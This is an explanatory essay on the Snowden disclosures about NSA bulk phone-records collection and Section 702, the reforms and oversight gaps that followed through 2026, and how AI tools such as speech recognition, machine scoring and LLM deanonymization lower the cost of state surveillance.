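# The Snowden revelations as a precedent for AI-enabled surveillance by democratic states

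## What Snowden disclosed and how the programs worked

The Snowden revelations were a series of press reports, beginning on 5 June 2013, about secret surveillance by the United States and its allies. The reports were based on classified documents that journalists received from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Many writers on AI now argue from this episode that democracies, as well as autocracies, may use AI for mass surveillance, since a government with elections, courts and a free press secretly gathered records on most of its own people. They add that oversight created after an exposure may not stop the next program, since overseers had already approved the NSA's work under interpretations of the law that the public had never seen.

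Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators found that the executive branch had spied on Americans without warrants for decades. The act created the FISA court, which reviews intelligence surveillance mostly in secret and hears only from the government. At first, its judges ruled separately on each application to monitor a suspect.

The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) recounts the history of the programs. It was written by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog within the executive branch that had access to classified files. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect two kinds of data without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The first was the contents of some international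 communications. The second was metadata (who contacted whom, when and for how long), which the NSA could gather in bulk, on everyone rather than on chosen suspects. His administration later brought this collection under the court's oversight. The phone records moved there in May 2006, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the collection of contents eventually came under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008. Snowden's first two big stories concerned these two programs, and the government soon confirmed both.

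### The phone-records program

The first document The Guardian published was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Secondary Order* of 25 April 2013. In it, a judge directed a business arm of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA "all call detail records" for calls within the United States, including local ones, and for calls between the United States and other countries. Verizon had to send new records every day until July. Each record listed both phone numbers, identifiers for the phone, and the time and length of the call. The records did not include names or what was said, although the government could match a number to a person with a reverse directory or a subpoena. The judge also barred the company from revealing that the order existed.

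The government renewed such orders about every ninety days. Only a company that received an order had a right to challenge it before the FISA court, and the company's customers did not know about the order. After the leak, one group of subscribers won an injunction against the program, but an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2015), vacated it because the subscribers had not shown that they were likely to establish standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue.

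Section 215 allowed the FBI to demand business records if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that they were relevant to an authorized investigation. Government lawyers argued that this covered records of the whole country's calls. Terrorists use telephones, they reasoned, and finding a terrorist's unknown associates requires tracing who called whom, which works only with a complete set of call records. They concluded that the complete set was necessary and therefore relevant. The FISA court accepted this argument in 2006 but issued no opinion explaining why until August 2013, after the leak.

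The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called the reasoning circular, because everything becomes relevant once the government has a tool for searching everything. Investigators who suspect a doctor of health-care fraud may subpoena many of that doctor's records, most of them useless, but the suspicion still limits whose records they can request. The board found some limit of that kind in every precedent the government cited, but none in the phone program. The same reasoning would also cover email, bank, car rental and hotel records, since terrorists use those services too. On this reading, the only limit left is "the government's technological capacity to ingest information and sift through it efficiently", which AI increases.

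A federal judge in New York accepted the government's reading of Section 215 in December 2013, so that reading was at least arguable. But almost nobody outside the government had been able to dispute it. The board thought officials should have said openly, when Congress renewed Section 215, that they meant to use it for continuous bulk collection.

The NSA kept the records for up to five years and used them for "contact chaining", which began with one phone number, the seed. Before an analyst could search a seed, one of 22 designated NSA officials (not a judge) had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that someone had used the number in connection with a terrorist group. The software then returned every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second set.

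Suppose each person in the chain has 100 contacts who have not yet appeared in it. The first step reaches 100 people, the second 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the third 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000. Real chains will often be smaller, since friends tend to call the same people. But a single taxi firm can connect thousands of strangers, which is roughly why NSA technicians could remove "high volume" numbers before analysts saw the data.

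The board calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, one seed number would lead to 5,625 numbers at the second step and over 420,000 at the third. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. At the board's rate, that puts more than 120 million phone numbers within three steps of a suspect, ignoring overlap between the chains. Analysts looked at about 6,000 numbers that year. Which figure seems to be the true measure of the program depends on whether one counts the numbers the agency could see or those it looked at.

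The suspicion test also did not apply to every search. From late 2012, the FISA court let the NSA automatically search from all approved seeds and copy the results, out to the third step, into a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without suspicion of a particular number, and could combine it with data from other programs. The court did not require the agency to log those searches for audit.

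### PRISM, upstream and Americans' messages

The 6 June 2013 story concerned the contents of messages. Section 702 allows the NSA to target foreigners it reasonably believes are abroad, and to compel US companies to help. The FISA court does not approve individual targets. As the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a second report in July 2014, the judges review only the procedures for choosing targets and the "minimization" procedures, which limit how agencies keep, use and share the data they collect on Americans.

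In PRISM, the larger of the two methods under Section 702, an analyst picks a foreign target and finds an account the target uses, such as an email address. This is called the "selector", and it must be a specific account or number, so it cannot be the word "bomb" or a person's name. The FBI, acting for the NSA, sends the selector to the provider, which must hand over the messages to and from it.

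The first reports in The Guardian and The Washington Post said that the NSA had "direct access" to the systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies, which the companies vigorously denied. The phrase came from an NSA slide, but the speaker's notes to the same presentation made clear that access depended entirely on what the providers supplied. The board's account of selectors and compelled disclosure fits the notes. Barton Gellman, who wrote the Post's story, later said that he was not happy with how he had written it. The companies were right that the NSA could not freely search their servers, but they did hand over users' messages in secret, under legal compulsion.

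Upstream collection takes messages in transit from the internet backbone that US telecommunications companies run. In 2013 the NSA searched this traffic for messages to or from a selector and for messages that mentioned one. Some messages travel in bundles, and if one message in a bundle matched and one end of the transmission was foreign, the NSA took the whole bundle, including unrelated messages, according to the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Privacy And Civil Liberties Board Mostly Unconcerned About PRISM Or Backbone Tapping*. The FISA court learned only in May 2011 that upstream collection reached further than the government had told it.

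Americans' messages enter the database even though no American is a lawful target. This happens when an American emails a foreign target, when an American's message is collected in a bundle with a target's, or when an analyst mistakes an American for a foreigner. The first is the ordinary case of what is called incidental collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2014 that the government could not assess the scope of incidental collection. The best public evidence came from the documents Snowden disclosed. The Washington Post examined about 160,000 conversations from them and found that more than nine in ten account holders were not the intended targets, and that nearly half of the files contained identifiers of Americans.

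The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence* treats the collection of Americans' messages as an inevitable by-product of targeting foreigners, because foreigners write to Americans. It also notes that the law forbids "reverse targeting", which means choosing a foreign target in order to read an American's messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, replies that the collection is not incidental, because the program sweeps in Americans' messages by design.

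This dispute is more about how agencies search the collected data than about the collection itself. Agencies can run US-person queries, which search the data for an American's communications. Critics call these backdoor searches because no judge has found cause to suspect the American. The board considered the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable, but thought that these queries and the unknown volume of incidental collection pushed the program close to the limit of what the Constitution allows.

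### Collection abroad, and by allies

The NSA faced fewer legal limits outside the United States, where most US intelligence collection runs under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order largely beyond the FISA court's review. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly broken into the links that connected Google's data centers around the world, and into those that connected Yahoo's, in a program called MUSCULAR. The NSA could already get users' mail from both companies through PRISM. It probably used MUSCULAR as well because PRISM required a target for each request, while abroad the agency could collect traffic in bulk and search it afterwards.

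GCHQ also ran its own bulk program, Tempora. The Guardian reported in June 2013 that the agency tapped fibre-optic cables carrying internet traffic through Britain and stored content for about three days and metadata for about thirty. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked with the NSA on cable and satellite interception, as BND employees told a parliamentary inquiry that ran from 2014 to 2017.

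Some of the wider claims were wrong. In late 2013, newspapers in France, Spain, Norway and Italy misread a set of NSA charts as proof that the agency was intercepting their citizens' calls on a massive scale. The charts showed counts of metadata that allied services had gathered on military operations abroad and passed to the NSA. There is good evidence that several democracies ran bulk programs, but not that the NSA recorded everything everywhere.

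### Bulk or targeted, metadata or content, collected or searched

The phrase "mass surveillance" tends to obscure differences between these programs. The phone-records program and Tempora were bulk collection, while PRISM was targeted. Targeted programs can still be large. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013. Timothy Edgar, who worked on privacy inside the US government from 2006 to 2013, writes in Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* that his former colleagues dislike the phrase because it obscures these differences and suggests a police state. He uses it anyway because the NSA collects far more data about ordinary people than the Stasi, the East German secret police, ever did. In his view, that makes "mass surveillance" an accurate description, even though the NSA serves an elected government and wants the data to find foreign targets.

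Officials also relied on the distinction between metadata and content. They were right that Section 215 did not allow the NSA to listen to anyone's calls, but the record of a call to a suicide hotline at two in the morning suggests what the call was about. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board observed that the circumstances of a call often suggest what the callers said, and that years of such records reveal far more once a computer can combine them. The leaked documents already described this kind of machine analysis.

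The difference between collecting data and searching it is probably the most important for AI. No person ever saw the vast majority of the phone records. Government lawyers therefore relied mainly on a safeguard at the search stage, the suspicion test, which they called the "cornerstone minimization procedure". The board saw no sign that anyone had used the records to harass or blackmail people, but it attributed much of the harm to collection itself. Journalists' sources and members of advocacy groups have reason to change whom they call as soon as the government stores everyone's records, whether or not anybody looks. The rules for searching can also change after the data is stored. With the corporate store in 2012, analysts could do more with the records they had, even though the phone companies handed over nothing new.

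### Official words and the Clapper exchange

Like "relevant", "target" was an ordinary word with an unexpected meaning. When officials said that Section 702 did not target Americans, they meant that no American was the intended user of a selector. An American who wrote to a target was not a "target", even though the NSA held the message and could search for it. A listener who didn't know this definition would naturally have taken the statement as a promise that the agency did not have Americans' messages.

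The best-known case concerns the word "collect". On 12 March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee*, Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly", adding that the agency might in some cases collect inadvertently. The NSA was then receiving records of most Americans' calls every day, under court orders that the government had requested. Wyden said in a June 2013 statement, reproduced by Common Dreams (2013), that he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day ahead and afterwards offered a chance to amend the answer.

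After the program became public, Clapper gave several explanations for his testimony. He told National Journal, in an interview quoted by emptywheel, that he had meant that the NSA "does not voyeuristically pore through U.S. citizens' e-mails". He told NBC that he had answered in the "most truthful, or least untruthful, manner", according to Mediaite's *James Clapper Apologizes For NSA Testimony, Upgrades 'Least Truthful' Answer To 'Erroneous'*. Then, in a letter dated 21 June, he called the answer "clearly erroneous", apologized, and said he had thought the question was about Section 702, not Section 215.

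Clapper's letter is partly plausible, since "inadvertently" is a fair description of how Americans' communications are collected under Section 702. But it is hard to reconcile with his NBC interview, where he said he had chosen the "least untruthful" answer, which implies he knew it wasn't true.

Another common explanation is that Clapper relied on a narrow official sense of "collect", in which data counts as collected only when an analyst examines it. His remark to National Journal gives this some support, because he answered a question about gathering data with a statement about reading it. But in his apology he said he had misunderstood the question, and the government's own lawyers used the word more broadly. In their 2006 brief to the FISA court, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cites, they used "all of the metadata collected" to mean the entire database, most of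 which no analyst would ever open.

According to The Hill's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for 'erroneous' statement to Congress*, Clapper also wrote that his staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing. He said he could correct it openly only because the government had since declassified the program. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the committee had let the false answer stand in the public record. Clapper's and Wyden's offices had known for nearly three months that the answer was wrong when the public learned of it from The Guardian.

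## What the reforms changed and what oversight missed

Congress responded to the disclosures in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 but changed Section 702 much less. The NSA has since given up the phone program, and the number of Section 702 targets has roughly quadrupled since 2013.

### The phone program after 2015

Under the act, phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed an order from the FISA court for each request. The request had to include a specific search term, such as a suspect's phone number. The companies then supplied call records for that number, its contacts and their contacts. The old program had gone one step further out. At the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's rate of 75 new contacts per number, dropping that step reduces how many numbers can be reached from one starting number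 from over 420,000 to about 5,700.

The NSA still received a great many records. The total rose from more than 151 million in 2016 to more than 534 million in 2017, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the opposite of the reform's purpose. In 2018, 14 court orders brought in another 434 million, or about 31 million per order. Following contacts out two steps is enough to produce numbers like these. If 5,700 people each make ten calls or texts a day, that makes over 20 million records in a year.

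The totals also include duplicates and phone numbers that businesses use for marketing, so they are a poor measure of how many people the program reached. It almost certainly covered far fewer Americans than its predecessor. But a program that starts from a few suspects can evidently collect hundreds of millions of records.

The replacement program ended mainly because it worked poorly. The NSA kept finding errors in the data and breaches of the rules, which recurred after it tried to fix them. In mid-2018 it announced that it would delete call records, and within a year it recommended ending the program, citing "logistical and legal burdens". Two members of the privacy board, in a statement published with PCLOB's review, put the cost at over $100 million in three years and said that companies' business records were difficult to use for intelligence. The reform may deserve some credit for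 the program's end, since it made the NSA depend on those records, but the agency itself decided that the program wasn't worth continuing.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The Section 702 program kept growing, from 89,138 targets in 2013 to an estimated 349,823 in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The number of people targeted is probably somewhat lower, because ODNI counts two accounts as two targets unless it knows that one person uses both.

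Nobody outside the government knows how many messages this brings in. The last public figure, from 2011, was 250 million internet communications a year. The *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) to a Senate committee estimates that it is now closer to a billion. Goitein, of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, based her estimate on the growth in targets, assuming that each target still yields about as many messages as in 2011. The government has refused lawmakers' requests for even a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications it collects.

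The government defends US-person queries by arguing that they collect nothing new, since analysts only search data the government already holds lawfully. Critics reply that the government holds it lawfully only because the target was a foreigner. To seek an American's messages from the start, agents would have needed a warrant or an individual order from the FISA court.

The FBI's record strengthened the critics' case. Without good reason, its agents searched Section 702 data for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). From 2018 to 2024, Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading Section 702 data about Americans in certain criminal investigations. Goitein testified that the FBI never complied with this requirement.

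In April 2024 a proposal for a much broader warrant requirement for these searches failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie. Congress instead passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which relies on controls inside the executive branch. FBI agents must write down their reason for searching for an American and get approval from a supervisor or attorney. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also bans most searches that agents run solely to find evidence of a crime.

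The 2024 act also widened Section 702. The government can now demand help from any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions such as homes and restaurants. It can also search the collected data to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, without suspecting them of anything.

### Did the 2024 reforms work?

The FBI's count of its US-person queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, calls this a 94% drop since 2022. More than half of the drop came before Congress passed the 2024 act, probably because then-director Christopher Wray had already introduced many of the same rules.

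Some older figures, such as the 2.9 million searches often quoted for 2021, are far higher but are a poor baseline. The FBI sometimes runs many searches together as a "batch job" and counts them all as US-person queries if even one search term belongs to an American. A few very large batches could therefore account for much of a year's count. The totals that the government first published for years before 2022 also include duplicates, which the FBI began removing only with its 2022 figures.

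Even the recent figures count search terms rather than people. One American may account for ten terms (a name, a passport number, several email addresses), and a term that agents search every day for a year counts once. The 94% figure also covers only the FBI. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported using 3,755 US-person terms to search message contents in 2023 and 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI's total that year.

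Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, nonetheless considers the 2024 act the most significant reform of Section 702 since 2008. He told CyberScoop (*The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026) that searches had dropped so far that the Justice Department's inspector general and the privacy board's staff wondered whether the FBI was being too cautious. ODNI's figures also support the view that the FBI does not use Section 702 for ordinary policing. In each year from 2023 to 2025, the FBI reported opening no criminal investigations outside national security on the basis of Section 702 data.

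Goitein accepted that the rate of violations seemed to have fallen among the searches overseers could check. Her main objection was that the FBI had not counted all of its searches.

One FBI system had a filter that let agents pick a foreign target's account, see a list of everyone who had communicated with it, and select a person from the list to read their messages. An agent who selected an American this way got much the same result as one who typed the American's email address into a search box. But the FBI did not treat using the filter as a query, so agents recorded no reason for using it and sought no approval, and auditors had nothing to review. Justice Department lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024, and the department told the FISA court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

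In March 2026 the FISA court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year, in an opinion that is still classified. According to press reports summarized by the Brennan Center, the judges found that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The court reportedly ruled that when agencies use these tools to find information on Americans, they must count the searches as queries. CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration planned to appeal. The ruling may matter for AI because an analyst can ask a model about a person without typing anything that looks like a search term.

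The Brennan Center concludes that the published counts for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete, and that audits of the logged searches cannot establish how well the agencies followed the rules. Gerstell responds that most of the filtered searches would probably have been lawful anyway, because agents were narrowing the results of a search that already complied with the rules. He acknowledges that no data exists to check this.

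The fall in logged searches is probably real, given its size and how much extra work the new rules created. But that work also gave agents a reason to use the filter instead, and nobody can say how often they did. An audit would not have caught this, because auditors see only what the FBI logs. The FISA court had the same problem with upstream collection before 2011.

The public does know much more about Section 702 than it did in 2013, largely because of the reforms. ODNI began publishing yearly statistics in 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act made many of them mandatory. The act exempted the FBI, whose mission is the most domestic of the agencies involved, from reporting its US-person queries. ODNI published the FBI's numbers anyway, starting with those for 2021, and Congress ended the exemption in 2024. Government lawyers also found the first filter themselves, and the FISA court published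 its findings about that filter.

### What the courts can review

The USA FREEDOM Act also gave the FISA court a panel of outside advocates with security clearances, whom the judges can appoint to argue for privacy or explain technology. In Goitein's view, the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. She also says the 2024 act weakened the advocates by limiting the issues they may raise and favoring former government officials for the role.

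The court does sometimes refuse the government. In February 2025 it rejected a request to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard that the law sets for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote their rules, and the court approved the request in April. The judges could catch this flaw because it was in a document they were reviewing. They are much less able to catch agents who break the rules in practice, because they depend on the agencies and the Justice Department to report violations.

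Ordinary courts hear both sides, but few people can bring a case because few learn that the government has collected their messages. The phone subscribers who sued after the Snowden leak lost their injunction because they had not proven standing. Criminal defendants are better placed because prosecutors must tell them when they intend to use certain FISA evidence, but ODNI reports that the government gave such notice in only two cases in 2024 and six in 2025.

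Agron Hasbajrami, whom the government had prosecuted on terrorism charges, did get a ruling. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data for his communications without a warrant, but she refused to throw out the evidence. Her ruling, which other courts do not have to follow, supports the critics' view that a search is a separate intrusion and needs its own justification even if the collection was lawful.

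A warrant rule would affect some searches much more than others. Of the FBI's 7,413 queries in 2025, at least 3,934 concerned Americans who were targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, where agents might sometimes have enough evidence for a warrant. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the American, such as the victim of a foreign hacker. Agents could hardly show probable cause against a victim, so a workable rule would need to exempt these searches or let victims consent to them. Intelligence agencies also argue that waiting for warrants would slow urgent investigations.

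### The 2026 lapse

Unlike most surveillance powers, Section 702 has an expiry date, so the government must periodically ask Congress to renew it. In spring 2026 the Trump administration wanted an extension without changes. Democratic support for the law then collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to lead ODNI temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress did not agree on an extension, and the law expired on 12 June.

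The surveillance continued because the expiry rules keep existing court approvals in force until they run out. The FISA court had given its one-year approval in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still hand over data, remain protected from lawsuits, and can be held in contempt by the court if they refuse. Letting the law expire is the strongest sanction Congress has, but in this case collection can continue for nine months after expiry.

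If Congress still has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. With nearly 350,000 targets, it could not realistically continue the program that way. Shortly before the expiry, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, that would authorize surveillance to fill the gap.

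In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. The government says that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, wanted to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Democrats had just won both houses in the midterm elections, but some of the law's Democratic supporters also wanted to act quickly. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting before the new Congress arrived because it would pass "a very different 702".

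Opponents of a quick renewal want to wait for the same reason. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 allied organizations asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill. Senator Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. Congress had not settled the question by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, reported no later decision.

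A warrant rule, if the new Congress adds one, would protect only Americans, and only when agencies search Section 702 data. Goitein, who supports such a rule, warned the Senate that reforming a single statute would probably make little difference to warrantless surveillance overall. Agencies could turn to powers with looser rules or buy the data from brokers. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, which also picks up messages between foreigners and Americans, has no expiry date.

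## What AI adds to collected data

Intelligence agencies have long collected more data than their staff could examine, as the NSA did with phone records. This shortage of staff protected many people who had no legal protection. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) that AI is about to remove that protection.

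Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records what people do, such as where they go and whom they talk to, from spying, which finds out what they say and what they mean. The internet made surveillance cheap because phones and credit cards produce the records automatically, but spying still required someone to listen to a tapped call and make sense of it. Language models can now summarize conversations and sort millions of them by topic. An agency that stored everyone's messages could ask who was planning to attend a protest, or whom a particular person confides in.

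Better analysis also makes collection more attractive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in an essay quoted in *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). There was less reason to record everyone's conversations when nobody could sort through them all.

### What the NSA had already automated

The NSA was trying to address its shortage of listeners long before chatbots. *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now!*, an article in its internal newsletter SIDtoday that The Intercept later published, described a tool called Voice RT that let analysts search recorded speech for keywords, like a "Google for Voice". In the sequel, *For Media Mining, the Future Is Now! (conclusion)*, Picone (2006) predicted that an analyst would be able to sort through millions of intercepted calls a day, get answers to questions such as "Where is the mayor of Baghdad?", and arrive at work to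 find the five best intercepts at the top of the queue.

Overseers seem to have paid little attention to speech recognition. The Intercept (2015) found no mention of it in the main public reports on the NSA after the leaks, including those of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at ODNI, complained that the outlet had confused what the NSA could do with what the law allowed it to do. The distinction is fair, but Litt would not explain the legal limits on the technique or even confirm that it existed. It is unclear from the documents how widely the NSA used speech recognition on Americans' calls.

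The NSA also collected images of faces. According to 2011 documents reported by The New York Times, it collected millions of images a day, about 55,000 of them good enough for face recognition. An NSA spokeswoman, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA leaks*, defended the work as a way to make intelligence more precise.

Machine learning on phone metadata came closest to screening a whole population. The June 2012 slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phone identifiers in Pakistan. Contact chaining started from a suspect's number, whereas SKYNET scored every phone on 80 features of its use and travel to find those with patterns similar to known couriers' phones.

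The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. Its analysts hid one at a time, trained the software on the others, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one from among 100,000 random phones. When they let it miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. After they added training examples from intelligence reports, that fell to 0.008%. Across 55 million phones, these rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms.

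One of the highest scores went to a journalist for Al Jazeera, probably because a reporter who covers militants travels much as a courier does. The analysts still thought the method was promising, since 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already NSA targets. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the agency knows whether it later improved the system, dropped it or used it. Some coverage suggested that the algorithm had led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, but SC Magazine considered this unlikely.

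So Schneier's limit was already weakening by 2012. But these tools depended on keywords or on features that engineers had chosen in advance, and a person still had to interpret the output. Language models can do much of that interpretation.

### What it would cost to watch every camera

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of using AI to interpret surveillance video in the United States. He assumes that the country has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model looks at one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 315 trillion frames a year. Each frame takes about 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process data. A fairly good open model costs $0.10 per million tokens, so each frame costs $0.0001. The yearly total is about $31.5 billion, or $315 per camera.

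Human guards could not watch 100 million screens at any realistic price. If each guard watched fifty, two million guards would have to be on duty at every moment.

Dwarkesh Patel adds that a given level of AI ability gets ten times cheaper every year, which would bring the bill to about $300 million in two years. He gives no source for that rate, but a slower decline would mainly delay his conclusion. After four years, the bill would be about $390 million if costs fell threefold a year and about $2 billion if they halved each year. These figures assume the task stays the same. A government might well spend the savings on better models or on processing more frames, since a person can walk past a camera in less than ten seconds.

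The estimate also covers only the cost of feeding images into a model. It leaves out the text the model writes, the network and storage for the video, recognizing one person across many cameras, and the staff to check the results. Most importantly, the government would need access to the cameras, many of which are privately owned. However, a simple motion detector could lower the cost by discarding millions of frames of empty corridors. The $30 billion is best read as a rough price for one part of the system, which a large state can now afford.

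### Identifying anonymous accounts

Researchers have more directly measured the fall in the cost of identifying people who write under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could work out who owned an account. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so they could check the answers. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person using the remaining details, such as career history and interests.

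The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and abstained on 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator would also have noticed the clues, but might have needed hours.

The team then ran a larger search, using the models to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. A model turned each account's posts into a short biography. Software compared the biographies by meaning and drew up a shortlist of 100 candidates for each person. Other models chose the best candidate and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the accepted matches were correct, the system found 45% of the people. An older statistical method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

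The more a person has written, the easier it is to match their profiles. In a test on Reddit film forums, the researchers split each user's posts into two profiles and tried to rematch them. With 90% of its matches correct, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The 67% is probably far too high for people who are trying to hide. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, users who link to their real names have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. Their only test on people whose identities were really concealed used partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by Anthropic. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and named 9 correctly, as far as the researchers could tell by checking manually. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training, but they did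 better when given more time to reason, which suggests they were not relying only on memory.

A government could still learn a lot from the careless majority. At these prices, trying to identify the owners of a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million. The agent would attach the wrong name to about 74,000 of the accounts if it made mistakes as often as it did on Hacker News.

### What counts as a query

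Under Section 702, the rules for US-person queries apply only when a search term identifies an American. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argues in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that a language model can bypass this condition.

Her argument depends on how such models search. Software can convert each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, convert a question in the same way, and retrieve the messages whose numbers are closest. An analyst who asks who is organizing a protest might therefore get the name of an American who never used the word "protest" and whose name the analyst never typed. The model has in effect searched everyone's messages to find that person.

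*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, finds more protection in the existing rules. In 2023 the NSA changed its procedures so that "processing" would not count as a query. Processing includes any step a machine starts in order to identify, label or organize the data, as long as the machine neither shows the information to a person nor acts on it. The FISA court approved the change, reasoning that privacy concerns arise only when someone sees the information or the government uses it. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that mines data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst runs a query.

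The court did not approve every automated use of the data. As an example of a use that could cause harm, it described an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. The note infers that a person must start every query, because the rules require a factual justification in advance and a model probably can't produce one without first accessing protected data. On that reading, an agency may not have a model search the database unprompted and produce names.

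Both accounts can be right. An analyst who asks a model about protest organizers has run a query, so the analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose. That requirement would rule out many questions about domestic politics. But because the analyst has not entered an American's identifier, the extra approval and counting requirements for US-person queries may never apply. The FISA court's reported March 2026 ruling on filters may narrow this gap.

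The exemption for processing would also allow a model to label every message by topic and political opinion before any analyst had seen one. That work once required thousands of readers, and a single query could then retrieve the results. Government lawyers cited limits on searching in defense of the phone program, but such limits protect people less when a machine has already interpreted the data.

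Faiza Patel sees similar problems in the minimization rules. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model might infer the name from the surrounding details, much as the agent did with the redacted interviews, leaving no request to audit. Agencies must also generally delete unreviewed data after five years unless an official finds that it has intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these findings, and the official might approve them without much thought.

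The rules are looser still for data collected under Executive Order 12333, which the FBI can search for information about Americans without any specific query rules. This data can include whole countries' communications. Through a program called SOMALGET, the NSA stored almost every mobile call in the Bahamas for 30 days.

### Data the government buys

Query rules do not cover data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended this requirement to shorter periods. Agencies argue that these rulings apply only when the government forces a company to hand over data. Because brokers sell willingly, agencies say they need no warrant, even for records as revealing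 as those in *Carpenter*.

In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel describes press reports that a Pentagon command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, argues that such purchases undermine the ban on bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act. In practice they do, because Congress restricted what the NSA could demand under particular laws but did not restrict purchases.

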